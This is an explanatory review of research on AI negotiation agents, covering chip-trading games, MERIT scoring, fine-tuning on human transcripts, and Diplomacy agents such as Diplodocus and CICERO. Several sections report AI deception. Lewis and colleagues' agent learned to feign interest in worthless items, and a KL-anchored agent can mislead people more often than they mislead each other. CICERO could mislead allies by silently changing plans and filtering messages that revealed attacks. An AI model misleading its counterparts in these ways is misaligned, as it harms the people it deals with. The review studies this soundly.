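In the coloured-chip game of Qian and colleagues, groups of GPT-4o players captured about as much of the possible surplus as groups of people did (62% and 59%, respectively), but they made more generous offers. Every player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player privately valued chips of the other colours at between 10 cents and $1. The three players took turns proposing trades, nine in total, and the other two accepted or declined each one.

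In the three-colour version, people gained an average of $1.21 from each successful trade they proposed, compared with $0.44 for GPT-4o. People's unsuccessful proposals would have earned them $1.83. People asked for more and faced more refusals, while much of the gain from GPT-4o's offers went to whoever accepted them. The group total includes everyone's gains, so it was about the same for people and GPT-4o.

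GPT-4o's accommodating play often led to forced regret, which occurs when an early trade leaves a player unable to accept a better one later. In one game, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. The researchers identified forced regret in hindsight. They excluded unsuccessful proposals because a player might make those to learn what others want.

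The best traders, the purpose-built Bayesian agents, each assigned a probability to every value the other players might place on their chips. If a player declined five red chips for five green ones, the agent ruled out every value above 50 cents for that player's red chips. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain, which depends on both the profit and the chance that someone accepts. Its successful proposals earned $3.17 on average.

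GPT-4o captured 62% on average and people captured 59%, but given the standard errors, GPT-4o's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points below the human one to 13 above it. Not every model comes this close to the human average, since Gemini 1.5 Pro captured only 42%.

Comparing the bargaining process can also mislead if researchers look at only one feature. Two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered to swap exactly one chip for another in about 90% of their proposals. The typical human trade was also balanced, so judging only by the ratio of chips given to chips received would make these models look very human. But people usually traded several chips at a time, and the small models gained much less.

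### Outcomes that people prefer

Researchers can also ask people which negotiation they would rather have had. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, used this approach for AgoraBench, a benchmark in which models buy goods under nine market conditions, such as a monopoly or a seller with a bad reputation. The buyer's score, called MERIT, combines three measures:

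consumer surplus = (buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − seller's cost)

negotiation power = (first asking price − price) / (first asking price − seller's cost)

acquisition ratio = similarity in meaning between the item bought and the item wanted

If the bicycle cost its seller $60, a price of $75 gives a consumer surplus of 25/40, or 0.63. The seller first asked for $95, so the negotiation power is 20/35, or 0.57. The acquisition ratio is 1 because the buyer got the bicycle they wanted.

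The weights were fitted to the choices of 180 online workers, who compared pairs of negotiations between models and picked the better one. The fitted weights were 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10, which gives the bicycle buyer a score of about 2.24. MERIT predicted the workers' choices with an ROC AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone. Most of the improvement probably comes from the acquisition ratio. For a given bicycle and asking price, the first two measures rise as the agreed price falls, so they rank any two deals in the same order as profit does. With the acquisition ratio added, the right bicycle at $75 can score higher than the wrong one at $65.

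These weights describe what people want from a buyer, not how they bargain. A model could earn a high MERIT score with a series of offers that no person would make. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480 for a camera, went down to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480 before agreeing. An outcome score can miss this kind of odd behaviour. People generally move toward the other side's price, and a buyer who lowers an offer risks seeming to act in bad faith.

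### Newer models and mixed groups

Many experiments with newer models include no human bargainers. Oh and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers, but only against another model. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated price negotiation to find failures that don't show up in outcome scores, and names human studies as a next step. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 supply-contract negotiations. It compares the models with a theoretical benchmark in which perfectly rational parties agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both.

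Vaccaro and Curhan summarise experiments by Kirshner and colleagues (2026) in which models bargained over supply contracts much as people do but were more likely to reach a deal. In the jersey disputes, however, GPT-4.1 and Gemini walked away more often than people did. The subject may explain the difference, since a supply contract is about dividing a gain, while the jersey dispute begins with insults and a sick child.

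Leading models can play repeated rock-paper-scissors more strategically than people, according to *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a program search for simple rules that explain how people and models play. The players don't talk and have nothing to agree on, so the result is weak evidence about bargaining.

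Behaviour may also change when people and models bargain with each other. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players faced opponents labelled as human or AI. When they had one of each, human players initially offered an average of 3.33 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. AI players similarly offered 3.23 and 2.58. Across all the mixed groups, opponents labelled human received about 0.73 points more, and this advantage showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. An agent that bargains exactly like a person could therefore still get worse offers than a person because others know or believe it is an AI.

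## Fine-tuning models on human negotiation records

If models bargain differently from people, an obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning on messages from records of human bargaining. In this section, human-likeness mostly means a statistical match with the tactics people use.

### How a model learns from a transcript

A developer first splits each negotiation into examples. For the bicycle sale, one example might contain the listing, the buyer's private limit and every message up to the seller's "I need $85." The target is the buyer's next message, and each of the buyer's other messages becomes the target of another example. *MUSE* (2026) uses a version of this method to train simulated users. It computes the loss only on the person's own words, so the model is trained to predict the message from the context but not to write the context.

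The loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over the *N* tokens of the person's message:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token | context and earlier tokens)

If the buyer wrote "I can do $75" and the model gave 75 a probability of 0.4, that token contributes −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the contribution falls to 0.51.

Over many negotiations, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people do each thing. In the earlier example, human buyers respond to a refusal by raising their offer in 50% of cases, appealing to sympathy in 30% and threatening to leave in 20%. A model that gives these tactics probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% has an average loss of 1.280 per choice, while a model with the human percentages has a loss of 1.030. The difference, 0.250, is the forward KL divergence from that example. Kang and colleagues point out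 that minimising cross-entropy is always equivalent to minimising this divergence. With enough representative records, imitation can therefore teach a model how often people threaten to leave as well as how they word the threat.

### What a transcript leaves out

Kang and colleagues describe human conversation as a mixture of speakers with different beliefs, goals and emotions, which the records don't include. This matters a lot in bargaining. Suppose half of all bicycle sellers have a minimum of $60 and accept a $70 offer 80% of the time, while the other half have a minimum of $80 and never accept $70. A model trained without the minimums learns that sellers accept $70 in 40% of cases. If it then sells a bicycle for someone who needs at least $80, it may accept $70. Adding the minimum to each training example would let the model learn the difference, but few records of real sales include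 minimums.

Transcripts also rarely record why people wrote what they did. A buyer who pauses at $75 might be bluffing, short of cash or losing interest, and the message can look the same in each case. Phan and colleagues partly addressed this for their simulated customers by using 2,155 conversations in which people had explained their messages and how they had understood the assistant's replies. The model learned to write a similar explanation before each message, and the assistant saw only the message. People's accounts of their own motives may still be incomplete.

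A negotiation transcript doesn't show what would have happened after a different move. If a seller accepts $75, we can't tell from the transcript whether they would have accepted $72. A model trained by imitation can therefore learn that buyers often offer $75 at this point, but not that they should have offered less.

### Eight tactics in Diplomacy

The most detailed attempt to measure negotiation tactics and then train models toward the human pattern used the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each represent a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Before each round of moves, they negotiate in private and can make promises that are not binding. All players then submit their orders at the same time.

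In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked for eight tactics in the messages from 4,000 games on the website WebDiplomacy, selected so that each game included several experienced players. The tactics were based on Aristotle's division of rhetoric into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. Meta's Diplomacy agent CICERO also learned from WebDiplomacy games.

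An LLM judge did the labelling. To check it, three of the researchers acted as experts and labelled 128 messages from another set of Diplomacy games. Their average agreement with each other was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then compared three small models as judges, each with four prompts. Qwen3-8B agreed most with the experts when its prompt included both instructions and examples. On average, the models agreed moderately with the experts, but more than the online workers who had labelled the messages for an earlier study.

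AC1 can be high for rare tactics even when annotators often disagree about which messages contain them. If two annotators each find five apologies in 100 messages, but only two are the same, AC1 is about 0.93, while the more common Fleiss' kappa is 0.37. Li and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the others. But the high agreement they report for apologies and compliments, both rare, may partly reflect the many messages that obviously contained neither. Agreement was weakest on personal thoughts.

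### Which tactics went with success

The researchers measured short-term success as the number of supply centres a player gained in a year. The table gives each tactic's simple correlation with these gains, followed by its coefficient in a regression that also included the other tactics and how much the player wrote.

| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation | Adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
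| Game move | Discusses a move by either player | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | Builds trust | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | Passes on news about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Justifies or speculates about moves | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | Praises or greets the recipient | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Restores the recipient's confidence | 0.15 | −0.25 |
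| Personal thoughts | Reveals opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Every simple correlation is positive, but four of the eight coefficients turn negative after the adjustment. This is probably partly because players who write a lot use more of every tactic and also tend to do well. Li and colleagues interpret the adjusted results as support for logic and credibility over emotion. The table doesn't fit that interpretation well, since reasoning has a negative coefficient and rapport, which they class as emotional, has the second-highest of the eight.

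The strongest simple correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Models that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners communicated more than losers in equally strong positions. Among players with five supply centres, the yearly averages were about 20 for winners and 13 for losers.

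None of this shows that a tactic causes success. A player with a reliable ally has more moves to discuss and is also more likely to gain territory. A player might reassure an ally because their joint attack is already failing, which would make reassurance look harmful.

### How far the models were from people

To compare people with models, Li and colleagues took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from the human games and had each model answer the partner's last message. The prompt described the board, the recent orders and the conversation so far. For each round, the judge recorded whether each tactic was present (1) or absent (0), and the researchers divided these values by the number of sentences. The averages over all rounds gave one list of eight numbers for people, **h**, and one for each model, **m**. They compared the lists in two ways:

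L2 distance = √ Σ(*m* − *h*)²

cosine distance = 1 − (**m** · **h**) / (|**m**| |**h**|)

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, while the cosine distance depends only on the proportions. Suppose people average 0.4 for game moves and 0.2 for rapport. A model with 0.2 and 0.1 has an L2 distance of 0.22 but a cosine distance of zero, because its proportions are the same. A model with 0.4 and 0.4 has a slightly smaller L2 distance, 0.20, but a cosine distance of 0.05. Cosine distance alone would therefore rank the first model as closer to people, even though it uses both tactics only half as often as they do.

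Dividing by the number of sentences makes the scores depend on message length too. A one-sentence message that proposes a move scores 1 for that tactic, while a four-sentence message with the same proposal scores 0.25. A wordy model can therefore have a large L2 distance from people even if it makes the same proposals.

Averages also don't show when behaviors occur or which ones occur together. An apology after a broken promise counts the same as an unprompted one. If messages are equally long, a player who discusses moves in half of them and builds rapport in the other half has the same averages as one who does both in the same half and neither in the rest. Negotiators would notice the difference, because a proposal may work better when it comes with a friendly word.

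Magistral-24B (Mistral, June 2025) was the most human-like of the three models, followed by the ordinary assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B and then a distilled version of Llama 8B. All three rarely shared personal thoughts or offered reassurance.

The distilled model learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, with an emphasis on mathematics and code. Li and colleagues suggest that this focus limits its ability to imitate human negotiation. The distilled model and the other Llama model derive from the same original model but bargained differently, so two ways of training the same model can produce different tactics. The focus on mathematics may not be the cause, however, because the distilled model also lacked the assistant training that the other one received. Reasoning models in general may not be less human-like either, since Magistral is also a reasoning model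 and was the closest to people.

### Training on successful players

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all three models with LoRA on 18,420 turns, keeping only messages from phases in which the player gained supply centres. They used this filter to select effective rather than average human negotiation, but it assumes that the messages contributed to the gains. A player might have sent a clumsy message and gained a centre because two rivals attacked each other.

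The training examples also contained much less information than the players had. Each consisted of a general instruction, one message from the partner and the player's reply. In one example, the partner asks for Sweden and the player answers that it depends on what England and France do. Without the board or the earlier conversation, a model can learn that players give such answers, but not when it makes sense to refuse Sweden.

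After training, the models' tactics were closer to people's. The cosine distance between them fell by 2.2% for the distilled Llama model, the furthest from people beforehand, and by 0.7% for Magistral, the closest. Li and colleagues don't specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. If they are relative, about 98% of the distilled model's original distance remained. The models' use of rapport, compliments and apologies moved most clearly toward the human level, but they still had difficulty with personal thoughts and reassurance.

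The models' vocabulary changed less consistently. The researchers counted words associated with credibility, logic and emotion, and found seven statistically significant changes across the three models, four toward human usage and three away from it. The distilled model used credibility words at a rate of 0.630, about twice the human rate of 0.317, and training raised this to 0.642. Pagan and colleagues similarly found that, on social media, fine-tuning on human text made some models easier to detect.

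The example messages show how a model can use a human tactic badly. After training, the distilled model made more concrete proposals, which the researchers count as an improvement. In one, it offered to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, though neither unit could get there in a single turn. The judge checks for talk about moves, so even an impossible plan can bring a model closer to the human average. Human players also joked, hedged and reopened old agreements, which the models seldom did even after training.

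Li and colleagues acknowledge that no trained model played a game. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can slightly shift the average mix of tactics, but it does not test whether the models would keep allies or win more territory.

### AgreeMate and its training data

*AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, 2024), an earlier university course project, tried to teach models the reasons for bargaining moves along with the words. The team fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 as a buyer, a seller and a generalist. Each training example included the situation, the conversation and a "thought process" that explained the strategy. The model picked an action, such as a counter-offer or a question, and then wrote a matching message. The team had first tried a one-billion-parameter model, but it kept putting its instructions and strategy into its messages,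 which might reveal to a seller how much the buyer can pay.

It is unclear which human records Chatterjee and colleagues used for training. They say that they trained on Deal or No Deal, a collection of dialogues about dividing a set of items, and tested on the Craigslist negotiations. But their training examples contained listing prices and target prices and were divided into buyer and seller sets, which fits the Craigslist data and not a task without prices, buyers or sellers. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains* lists a price for each item, and Hugging Face also lists each negotiator's role and target. The training data therefore probably came at least partly from Craigslist. If so, the tests don't show that a skill learned on one kind of negotiation carried over to another.

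The source of the reasons is also unclear. The Craigslist records don't contain what people were thinking, so someone or something must have inferred it afterwards. A plausible explanation for a $75 offer may not be the buyer's actual reason for making it.

The fine-tuned models' loss on held-out examples levelled off at about 4.05. If this is the usual per-token average in natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1.7%, which would be poor for simple conversations about prices.

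One sample dialogue between the trained buyer and seller, about a car charger, has the casual phrasing of a real sale but makes little sense because it mixes up who is paying whom. The seller comes down to $8, and the buyer answers "I can give you $8 for 7", adding that this would still leave a profit. The seller then expresses surprise that the buyer would pay so much.

Chatterjee and colleagues also tested Llama models without fine-tuning on 30 Craigslist scenarios, with and without an instruction to reason before each move. The average gap between the final price and the seller's target was 58% of the distance between the two sides' targets without the instruction and 104% with it, so the typical deal with reasoning roughly met or beat the buyer's target. Reasoning out loud evidently doesn't make a model bargain more evenly. All of these tests were between models, so they don't show how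 the fine-tuned versions would do against people.

### Imitating eBay bargainers

Newer work uses records of real sales, which are far more numerous than role-plays. According to a model description on FriendliAI, a service that hosts AI models, Xinyang Hu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 50,000 bargaining sessions sampled from 5.9 million on eBay. Given the item, price, participants' profiles and history, the model predicts the next action, such as an offer or a refusal. It also predicts the price, any message, the tactics in that message and the response time.

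Only about 3% of the eBay bargaining sessions included any messages, so the model had about 1,500 conversations from which to learn how people argue for a price. Hu therefore considers its predictions of tactics unreliable. A second version, trained on 14,000 sessions that all included messages, predicts tactics better but is a poor guide to the typical eBay sale.

In 2,000 simulated sessions, the main model reached a deal 38.2% of the time, compared with about 43% in the human records. The difference is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A further training pass through the data lowered the deal rate to 34.0%, which Hu attributes to overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). The model's lowest loss on held-out data, about 0.10, isn't comparable to AgreeMate's 4.05, because most of the eBay model's output is a fixed format that is easy to predict.

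Hu recommends running a fine-tuned model by picking each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. A model that always picks the most likely token gets stuck in loops. Even without loops, a bicycle buyer that always made the most common offer would never threaten to leave, although the model had correctly learned that 20% of people do.

The eBay description contains no live test against people, though such tests are feasible. In *PieArena* (2026), students taking a negotiation course completed 89 negotiations with language-model agents in class and 55 more as a final assignment. The 2018 agents of He and colleagues, which learned from the Craigslist records, also bargained with people but were much simpler than today's language models.

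### Keeping the order of moves

Two other methods from 2026 try to preserve the sequence of moves, which average tactic counts ignore. *TRACER* (2026) first fine-tunes a simulated customer on real dialogues, then trains it with reinforcement learning in conversations with an assistant. The customer is rewarded when the course of the whole conversation resembles that of a real one, as measured by dynamic time warping. As in on-policy distillation, the model gets feedback on situations that its own mistakes lead to, which plain imitation doesn't provide.

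*METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) skips fine-tuning and has the model look up what people did in similar situations. A language model labels the tactic in each message of the human transcripts, and a program groups similar points in the conversations. For each group, the program stores the sequences of tactics that followed and scores them by how the negotiations ended. The score favours sequences with a long record of success. The statistic used for this gives about 0.71 to a sequence that worked in 80 of 100 negotiations, but only 0.34 to one that worked in both of its two. During a new negotiation, the program finds the most similar group and suggests both a next step and a longer plan.

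A language model also proposes its own tactics and flags human moves that seemed to fail, so the approach is not pure imitation. A sequence may have scored well because the counterparty was easy to convince, which is also a problem with the Diplomacy correlations.

Yang and colleagues tested their agent with human participants. As a buyer on the Craigslist task, it succeeded in 48.3% of negotiations, compared with 28.3% for a model with an ordinary prompt and 46.7% for the best competing method, which also takes advice from past conversations. All the success rates on this task are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 negotiations per method. If so, the agent's advantage over the ordinary prompt is a little more than two standard errors, and its advantage over the competing method is a single negotiation. The test didn't measure whether the agent bargained more like the people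 in the transcripts.

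## Training for better deals while staying close to human play

A bicycle buyer trained to imitate people also copies their mistakes. If people often pay $85 to a seller who would have taken $70, the buyer will too. Rewarding the buyer for the money it saves should help, but this reward doesn't favour human ways of saving money. The buyer may keep repeating one price or drift into language that no person would use. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to improve an agent's deals while keeping its moves and words statistically close to people's. In this section, "human-like" mainly means close in this statistical sense, though one of the agents also passed as human.

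### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is an early attempt that predates large language models. In its game, two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole set. Some items have value to both players, so they can't both score 10. They chat, and then each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

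Online workers produced 5,808 dialogues, earning 15 cents for each and a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. They reached agreement 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues. Given one player's values, it learned to predict both players' words and then the final division. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily, partly because there are many ways to word a counter-offer but few ways to agree. The probability of countering is spread over many sentences, so "deal" can be the most likely single reply even when most people would have countered.

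They then tried two improvements. The first was reinforcement learning through self-play, in which one copy of the network negotiated with another. If the first copy scored above its running average, training made the words it had used more likely. When the researchers updated both copies, the language drifted from human English, so they froze the second copy and gave the first an imitation update after every four reward updates.

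The second improvement was planning, which did not change the network's weights. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates and simulated five complete continuations of the conversation for each. It then sent the candidate with the highest average score. The agent could play both sides in these simulations because it had also learned to predict the other player's words.

These are the results against people, with failed negotiations counted as zero except in the last column:

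| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Agreement | Agent's score when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Self-play | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Self-play and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

When failed negotiations are counted, planning raised the agent's average score but self-play lowered it, so the results only partly support Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that pursuing the reward works better than imitation. The agent that combined the two methods outscored its human partners, mainly because they scored so poorly. Against the frozen imitation network, the same agent had scored 8.3 and reached agreement 94% of the time. It often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked against the network, but many people chose to take zero points rather than give in.

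The researchers also measured how far the agents had moved from human language. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower figure on people's messages means the model predicts those messages better. Self-play raised it only from 5.5 to 5.9. In another test, each agent ranked 2,083 human messages as possible replies. The message the person had actually sent came 522nd on average for the imitation agent, 518th after self-play and 844th with planning. Planning therefore changed what the agent chose to say much more than self-play did. Lewis and colleagues point out that this may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

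Some of the new behaviors were odd, though. The agent with both improvements sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. In the human dialogues, messages that began with "Deal" usually ended the negotiation, so the network had probably learned to associate that opening with acceptance.

### Interest in worthless books

In one negotiation, there were four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and everything else was worth nothing. The agent first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, the agent said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted and scored 6 points, while the agent scored 10. By first asking for books that were worth nothing to it, the agent could present giving them up as a concession.

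Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of such feigned interest and call this learned deception, since nobody had programmed the tactic. They don't say how often it happened or how often people did the same. The agent in this example never claimed to value the books, and a greedy opening demand would look the same. Still, the example shows how a reward can favour misleading messages. The researchers note that people in the training dialogues were generally honest, so an imitating agent would rarely deceive. A planning agent instead picks the candidate message with the highest expected score.

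### Protecting the wording

He et al. looked for a way to change an agent's strategy without making its language worse. They trained two kinds of agent with the same rewards. One chose its words directly. The other chose from fewer than ten kinds of coded move, such as propose(price=75), and reused people's sentences.

On the Craigslist task, the agents that chose words directly became highly repetitive. When the reward was the agent's own utility, three sentences made up 82% of everything it wrote. It nearly always began with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. With rewards for fair deals or for long conversations, three sentences made up all of the agent's messages. People rated the utility-trained agent 1.7 out of 5 for human behaviour, compared with 2.8 for the code-based agent with the same reward. The comparison may be unfair to word-level training. On the books-and-hats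 task, where the two ratings were the same, He and colleagues left out the regular imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had used.

Codes can keep an agent's sentences human while its strategy becomes less human. The agent that refused to change its price used codes, and it reached agreement in only 22% of its chats. Another agent was rewarded for long conversations. As a buyer, it asked questions in 42% of its messages, compared with 30% for the other agents, and waited for the other side to submit an offer. These are coherent ways to prolong a chat, which few buyers would want to do.

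A hand-written rule worked better. An agent that split the difference whenever it made a counter-offer got a rating of 3.6, reached agreement in 75% of its chats and earned more than the human players did. But to write such a rule, the developer must know in advance which human habits matter, such as making small compromises.

### A penalty for unusual moves

Another remedy is to measure how far the agent departs from human play and subtract a penalty. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use this objective:

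expected utility − λ × KL(agent ‖ people)

"People" here means a model that imitates human play, called the anchor. The KL divergence is zero if the agent chooses each move as often as the anchor does, and λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from it. If the utility of each move is fixed, the best probabilities follow a simple rule:

agent's probability ∝ human probability × exp(utility / λ)

Suppose people feign interest in a worthless item 10% of the time, and that doing so earns 7 points on average, compared with 5 for being straightforward. The human odds of feigning are 1 to 9. The rule multiplies these odds by exp(2/λ), because feigning earns 2 more points.

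| λ | Odds multiplied by | How often the agent feigns interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.65 | 15.5% |
| 1 | 7.39 | 45.1% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

With λ at 1, an agent that always feigned interest would earn 7 points but lose ln 10, or 2.30, to the penalty, leaving 4.70. Copying people exactly would earn 5.20 with no penalty. Feigning interest 45% of the time would earn 5.90 and lose 0.41, leaving 5.49, the highest possible score.

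The anchor therefore limits a human tactic but doesn't remove it. It is much better at preventing behavior that people almost never show. Suppose a garbled message also earned 7 points, but people sent it only once in a million turns. The agent would send it about 7 times in a million with λ at 1, and only 0.3% of the time even with λ at 0.25. So an anchored agent can keep writing ordinary English while misleading people far more often than they mislead each other.

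The penalty is the backward KL divergence, so it also does little to discourage an agent from dropping moves that people make. For example, if 20% of bicycle buyers threaten to leave and the agent never does, but it uses the other tactics in their human proportions, the divergence is only 0.22.

### Diplomacy without messages

Bakhtin and colleagues used this objective to train Diplodocus, an agent that plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. Players can cooperate only through their moves, such as supporting a neighbour's attack. A chess program can become unbeatable by playing against itself, but a Diplomacy program also has to fit in with the habits of potential allies, and playing against itself can teach it habits that people don't share. DORA, an earlier agent that learned without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In a tournament of seven-player games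 against people, it averaged only 13% of the score, when an equal share is 14%.

The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third of the 43 participants, human and AI, with at least five games. The standard error was about 4 percentage points, so the researchers don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

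The researchers measured human-likeness by checking how often the move to which the trained network gave the highest probability matched the move a person had made, using about 630 human games held out of training. Diplodocus remained good at predicting human moves as it became a stronger player. Agents trained without the penalty got worse at it, including one that had started out imitating people, so starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent close to it during training.

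But Diplodocus didn't simply play the moves its network predicted, so its play could be less human than the prediction test suggests. The anchor mainly helped it predict human players. For those predictions, it assumed a mixture of λ values up to 0.1, since some people play more conventionally than others. For its own moves after the first turn, it used a λ of only 0.0001. Scores in the game run from 0 to 1, and at that λ, a move that people make a tenth as often as another needs an expected score only 0.0002 higher to become equally likely.

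### CICERO adds conversation

CICERO, Meta's agent for the full game of Diplomacy, was anchored to human play. Its language model learned from almost 13 million messages in human games, but a separate planner chose its moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it played in an online league in 2022.

Meta AI (2022) gave an example of why imitation wasn't enough. A player could write, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the training data, such messages appeared only after a real agreement, so an agent that only imitated people might leave Paris even if leaving was a terrible idea. CICERO's planner also used a model of what people do after such a conversation, but weighed that model's predictions against the value of each move.

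After each message CICERO sent or received, its planner chose moves for both players in the conversation. The language model then wrote a message to fit the plan, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or were likely to harm CICERO's position. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that used only the conversation. The added information also helped the model predict human messages slightly better, with a perplexity of 7.7 instead of 8.0, so tying language to a strategy didn't make it less human.

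Over 40 games, CICERO's average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It also passed as human. No message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing an AI, although one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards. The website told players that it took part in AI research, but not that these games included an AI. Turns lasted only five minutes, so players had little time to wonder about strange messages.

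Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as largely honest and helpful to the player it was talking to. Its messages reflected the move it planned at that moment, and the training data for the component linking messages to moves excluded conversations in which players seemed to be lying. But the planner could later choose a different move without CICERO telling anyone, and the filters could block a message that revealed an attack. CICERO could therefore mislead an ally without writing anything false at the time.

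### CICERO's honesty and persuasion

Winning games doesn't show that CICERO negotiated well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) organised 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO. This time, the human players knew that some of their opponents were computers. They entered their planned moves before each round of talks, and marked both the lies they told and the messages they suspected were lies. The researchers could then compare plans, promises and final moves.

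A copy of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. CICERO had 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. The result still suggests that CICERO was the stronger player, but by a smaller margin than the win count alone would indicate.

The researchers ran 180 games between copies of CICERO to test whether conversation helped. Three of the seven copies could send messages. Some sent normal messages, some sent only information about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best condition added just 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. CICERO's skill therefore seems to come mostly from its planner, although conversation might matter more with human players, who weren't in these games.

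CICERO was also less persuasive than people. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been part of their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in 10.9%.

CICERO also broke fewer promises than people did. The detection program found a broken commitment in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other, though these rates are rough because only about half of the flagged cases were real. Yet players suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people. They spotted only five of the 45 messages that people had marked as lies to other people. Players also lied more often to CICERO. By a rough calculation, they marked about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to people.

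Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says more bluntly in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." This can be consistent with the low rate of broken commitments, because most messages don't commit the sender to a particular move. A message can be full of phrases that Diplomacy players use and have little connection to the plan without breaking any promise.

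Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO can no longer pass as human once players know that such agents exist. They base this on an F-score, which combines how many of the AI players people found with how often they were right. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. But around two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of CICERO. If the F-score measures success at finding these copies, someone who labelled every opponent as CICERO would also have scored about 0.8. Players clearly grew more suspicious during the games, but this doesn't show that they could reliably pick out the humans.

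### A buyer trained only on its savings

Reinforcement learning can now turn a general language model into a tough bargainer without any human dialogues about the task. For Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a reward is verifiable if software can calculate it from the outcome, with no human or LLM judge. When there is a deal, the buyer receives:

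reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

When the budget is above the seller's cost, this equals the consumer surplus in MERIT, so the $75 bicycle again earns 0.63. Walking away gives zero, and offering more than the budget gives −1. In some negotiations the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, so any deal is a loss and the buyer should walk away.

The buyer was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and it practised on 802 Amazon products. Another copy of the model played the seller, while software stopped it from selling below cost. Each turn, the buyer wrote private reasoning, a message and a formal move such as an offer of $35. Training went through four phases:

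1. In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers, where it had previously opened close to its budget.
2. From round 12 to round 20, its offers were so low that many talks ended without a deal.
3. From round 20 to round 30, it raised its opening offers a little, and sellers agreed more often.
4. From round 30 to round 60, its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of talks still ended in a deal. Conversations also became longer.

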